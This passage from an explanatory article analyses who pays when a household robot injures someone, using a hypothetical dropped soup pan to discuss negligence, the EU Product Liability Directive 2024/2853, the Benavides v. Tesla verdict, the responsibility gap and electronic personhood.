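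| Remote operator's employer | The operator was careless | The picture arrived late and the operator had two seconds |
| Owner | The owner was careless in letting the robot carry the soup | It had carried pans for three months without dropping one |

The employer appears in the table because employers generally have to pay for harm that their staff carelessly cause at work.

### Negligence and defects

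Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and hurting someone as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, in a case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a slip sensor would add €40 to the price of each robot and prevent one injury like the visitor's for every 1,000 robots sold. The expected loss is €60,000/1,000, or €60 per robot, so the maker should have fitted the sensor. If the sensor cost €100, leaving it out would not be careless by this test.

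The formula also applies to the owner. Carrying the pan herself would take 20 seconds, worth about 10 cents at €18 an hour. If one dropped pan in ten injures somebody this badly, relying on the robot is reasonable only if it drops fewer than one pan in 60,000. A robot that meets Brooks's 99.9% standard could drop one in 1,000, so the owner should carry the pan herself. Courts rarely have such exact figures and would more likely ask what a sensible person would have done.

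Under strict product liability, a robot's maker can be liable even if it was careful. The injured person has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. American courts usually distinguish several kinds of defect. A bad motor in one gripper is a manufacturing defect, while a gripper that slips on every wet handle has a design defect. A manual that fails to mention wet handles may be a defect too. For designs, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, so the price of adding a slip sensor matters even under strict liability.

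*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), the EU's new law on defective products, keeps the EU's single test for defectiveness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, regardless of what the particular owner believed. The test concerns safety, not usefulness, so a robot that fails to carry anything is not defective in this sense.

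The directive doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. If a robot drops a sock, its maker could reasonably argue that everyone knows robots sometimes drop things, but people can fairly expect more of a robot that carries boiling liquid.

### Is overtrust the owner's fault?

The maker's best defence is the manual, but under the directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A court considering a product's foreseeable use must also include "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances". The directive's preamble gives the examples of a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children.

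The owner's mistake resembles these examples. She had seen about 180 successful trips, which is enough to persuade most people but statistically rules out only drop rates above about one in 60. Few owners would do that calculation, but the maker should know that people rely on a machine more after it has worked well for them.

The maker could also have programmed the robot to put down anything heavier than 2 kg, since a robot can estimate a load from how hard its motors are working. A limit that appears only in the manual is difficult to defend when the robot could have enforced it. Meeting a technical standard would help the maker's case but might not be enough to win it.

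Some misuse would still be unreasonable. If the robot had dropped two pans that week, or the owner had disabled a load limit, a court could decide that the maker did not have to design for her behaviour. The directive leaves judges to decide which misuse is unreasonable, and they have not yet had any cases under it.

Advertising makes the maker's position worse, because a court has to consider, among other circumstances, how the product was presented. If the maker's advertisement showed the robot serving soup to guests, the maker would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable. The visitor would not have to show that she or the owner had seen the advertisement, because the test is what the public may expect. Her claim would be easier than that of the Tesla customers in California, who lost the right to sue as a group because they had not proved that they all saw the same statement.

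Overtrust can therefore be both the owner's fault and a defect in the maker's design. Under the directive, a third party's fault does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the injured person. The owner is a third party, so the visitor can claim her full €60,000 from the maker, which may then try to recover some of it from the owner under national law. But if the soup had burned the owner, a court could reduce her compensation or refuse it.

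This arrangement seems fair because the visitor did not overtrust the robot, and her compensation should not depend on how carefully her friend read the manual.

### Software, remote help and evidence

The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, which settles a question lawyers used to argue about. The visitor can therefore sue the supplier of the gripping software as well as the robot's maker, and either may have to pay her in full. If the maker is outside the EU, as many humanoid makers are, she can also sue the importer, and no contract can remove any of these rights.

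The directive applies less clearly to remote help. It does not cover services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if the maker controls it and the robot needs it for one of its functions. The system that connects the operator to the robot probably qualifies. It is unclear whether the operator's mistake would count as a defect in that component, so the visitor would be wise to sue the operator's employer for negligence too. Her claim would be simpler if the gripper opened because the internet connection failed, since a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection can be defective.

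Her main difficulty would be evidence. She has a scar and a dented pan, while the maker has the robot's video, its grip measurements and the operator's commands. Under the directive, a claim could go like this:

1. The visitor presents enough facts to make her claim plausible.
2. The court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence. It can require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, and it can protect trade secrets.
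3. If the maker fails to disclose evidence as required, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
4. The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.
5. If the case is still too technical for her to prove, she needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. The court then presumes the rest.
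6. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

The fifth step matters most for robots that learn, because the visitor would not have to explain why a neural network loosened the robot's grip. Even the maker's own engineers might be unable to explain that.

Disclosure applies only to evidence that the maker has, so a maker whose robot records nothing has little to hand over. Where the law requires a robot to log its operation, a missing log leads to a presumption of defect. If logging isn't required, a maker who wants to avoid disclosing evidence might prefer to leave out the event recorder that Murphy and Woods recommend. That could backfire, because a maker without records would also find it harder to disprove a presumption.

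The maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the defect comes from software it still controls, including updates. It therefore remains responsible for an update that weakens the robot's grip. The visitor has three years to sue once she knows about the damage, the defect and whom to sue, but claims generally expire ten years after the product first reaches the market.

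### Which robots the new rules cover

The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the 1985 directive was to continue for products sold before that date, so neither would have covered a robot that reached the market on 9 December itself. A correction has since changed the start to "after 8 December", according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from the law firm Reed Smith.

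Which rules apply depends on when the maker or importer first supplies the robot for sale or use in the EU. If that happens before the new rules take effect, the robot comes under the old ones, even if a shop sells it later. The old rules also impose strict liability but lack the new provisions on disclosure. A later update could bring the robot under the new rules if it changes the robot substantially, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. An update that let a floor-cleaning robot cook would probably qualify.

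Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. By late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany has since finished, passing its law on 8 October and publishing it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria had consulted on a draft but had no government bill by 4 December.

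The delay could harm claimants, because people generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. If the pan fell in a country without a new law, the court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as it could, but it could not invent a presumption that contradicts national law.

National laws will also differ on some points. A maker can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Germany keeps this defence for most products, while Finland will continue to exclude it. Finland and Sweden also plan less demanding wording for when a case is too difficult for the claimant to prove, but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this.

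### The proposal that the EU withdrew

The directive covers makers, importers and others in the supply chain, so it does not help the visitor sue the owner. A separate 2022 proposal would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove by giving claimants access to evidence and letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal on 11 February 2025, according to Lexis+'s *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*.

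Some politicians want the withdrawn AI liability rules back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including how to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. The parties are divided. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Green member who said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

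The comparison is a good argument against exempting AI companies from liability, but the product directive already covers exploding chargers. A stronger example for new rules would be a hotel that carelessly puts a robot with no defect in the wrong place, because the guest then has to prove the hotel's fault under ordinary national law.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In a Florida case, a jury divided the blame for a crash between an inattentive driver and the maker of his automated car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

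In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The first two sums are Tesla's share of a total loss of about $129 million. The punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, make up more than four fifths of what Tesla would have to pay.

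Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs relied partly on Tesla's marketing. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that even the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Tesla later objected that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, but the judge rejected this, according to Electrek (2026). Electrek also reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement.

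Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court of appeals. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, supported Tesla, objecting to what it sees as a new duty to fit cars with non-standard features. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

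The Chamber's argument would be harder to apply to household robots, because too few exist to tell which safety features are standard. A rule that compared each maker only with its competitors could also let every maker in a young industry leave out a cheap sensor.

One jury's percentages do not bind another jury, and the appeal may still change the result. The division of fault matters to the injured person because in Florida each party generally pays only its own share. If a Florida jury found the robot's maker 33% responsible for the visitor's €60,000 loss, the maker would owe her €19,800. She would have to get the remaining €40,200 from the owner, who might have neither savings nor insurance. Under the EU directive, the maker would owe her the full €60,000 if the robot was defective.

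### Factory robots

Courts have dealt with injuries from industrial robots for decades. In January 1979 the arm of a parts-retrieval machine killed Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. In 1983 a jury awarded his family $10 million against the machine's maker, Litton Industries.

Injured American workers usually can't sue their employer because workers' compensation pays them instead, so they often sue the machine's maker. But in 2006 a New York appeals court dismissed claims over a robotic loading system at a General Motors plant because the defendants had supplied only components, which were reasonably safe at the time. The software supplier in the visitor's case could try a similar argument, because the EU directive doesn't hold a component maker liable if the defect came from the design of the whole product.

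### The responsibility gap

The idea of a responsibility gap for machines that learn comes from a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, which Hedlund and Persson discuss.

Suppose the robot had kept learning in the owner's kitchen and gradually loosened its grip because this saved power. Nobody chose the weaker grip, and perhaps nobody could have predicted it. A negligence claim against the maker might then fail, which is the gap Matthias described. A claim under the EU directive would probably not fail, because under its preamble a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

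Strict liability therefore closes most of the gap in financial compensation. In countries that allow a defence for undiscoverable defects, a maker could still argue that no expert could have found the defect. But engineers already know that learning systems can learn unwanted behaviour, so a court might reasonably find that the danger was discoverable even if the specific behaviour was not.

Matthias was writing about moral responsibility, though, and compensation doesn't settle who deserves blame. If nobody could have foreseen the weaker grip, perhaps nobody is to blame. That may be acceptable for a broken wrist, provided someone pays for the treatment. It is harder to accept after a death, when relatives may want a person to answer for it, and a criminal conviction generally requires a guilty mind or at least serious carelessness.

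### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described the opposite problem, in which a person gets too much of the blame. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator who had little control over an accident takes the blame for it, which protects the reputation of the machine and its maker.

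In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at her phone instead of the road. They also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

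Elish's idea explains part of this. Uber had given Vasquez a job that people are known to do badly, watching a machine that rarely needs help, and only she faced a criminal charge. But she might have prevented the death if she had been watching the road. McGee's case fits the idea even less well. He was driving his own car at high speed, and the jury still assigned a third of the blame to Tesla.

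The remote operator in the visitor's case would fit much better. An operator who took control two seconds before the pan fell, with a delayed picture and no sense of how firmly the gripper was holding it, could have done little. The maker might still blame "operator error". It would have less to gain by doing so under the EU directive, because this would not reduce what the maker of a defective robot owes the visitor, but the operator could still lose their job.

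### Robots as electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament included its suggestion of electronic personhood in a formal resolution. It asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, a legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots responsible for repairing any damage they cause. It also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options.

More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter in 2018. They wrote that it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and relied on a picture of robots distorted by science fiction. They also rejected each legal model for the new status. Treating a robot like a natural person would imply that it had human rights, such as a right to dignity or pay. Treating it like a company or a trust would not work either, because both depend on people to act for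 them.

The objection about abilities has weakened since 2018 as robots have improved, but it was never the most important one, since a robot could own an insurance policy without being clever. It matters more whether personhood would help the person the robot injures. If the robot had a fund of €50,000 and were the only party liable, the visitor would be €10,000 short, and the maker would risk only what it had paid into the fund. If the maker stayed liable as well, the visitor would be fully protected, but the robot's personhood would add nothing that ordinary insurance could not.

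The EU's new directive keeps liability with companies and does not let national law cap what they owe an injured person. Compulsory insurance is still worth considering, particularly for the owners and operators whom the directive does not cover, and it does not require making robots legal persons.

### What the laws of robotics imply about who pays

None of the three main sets of laws mentions compensation, but each suggests something about who should pay.

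| Laws | Who would answer for the dropped pan | What the visitor would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | The robot, for injuring a human being | Nothing, because the robot has no money |
| Murphy and Woods | The people who deployed an unsafe combination of robot, operator and owner | Whatever the law provides |
| Brooks | The maker, through lost sales | Nothing, because she is not a customer |

Asimov's laws are also built into the robot at the factory, so a robot that broke the First Law would presumably have a manufacturing defect, and the defendant would be its maker, as in product liability. But the First Law forbids every injury, so the maker would have to pay even for a burn that no reasonable design could have prevented. This is stricter than any of the legal rules above.

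Murphy and Woods come closest to addressing the law, and they expected ordinary product liability to apply to robots. Their requirement that the whole work system be safe would stop the maker from defending the gripper, the operator's screen and the manual separately when the combination caused the danger. The requirement is less clear about the owner's responsibility. A hospital that puts a robot to work is plainly deploying it, but it would be unreasonable to hold a private household to "the highest legal and professional standards", since most people have no professional standards for household tasks such as serving soup.

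Brooks's first law would help the visitor's lawyer, although none of his laws gives her a legal claim. If a robot's appearance makes a promise about what it can do, its hands and confident walk to the table are part of its presentation. A European court has to consider that presentation when it decides how much safety people could expect.
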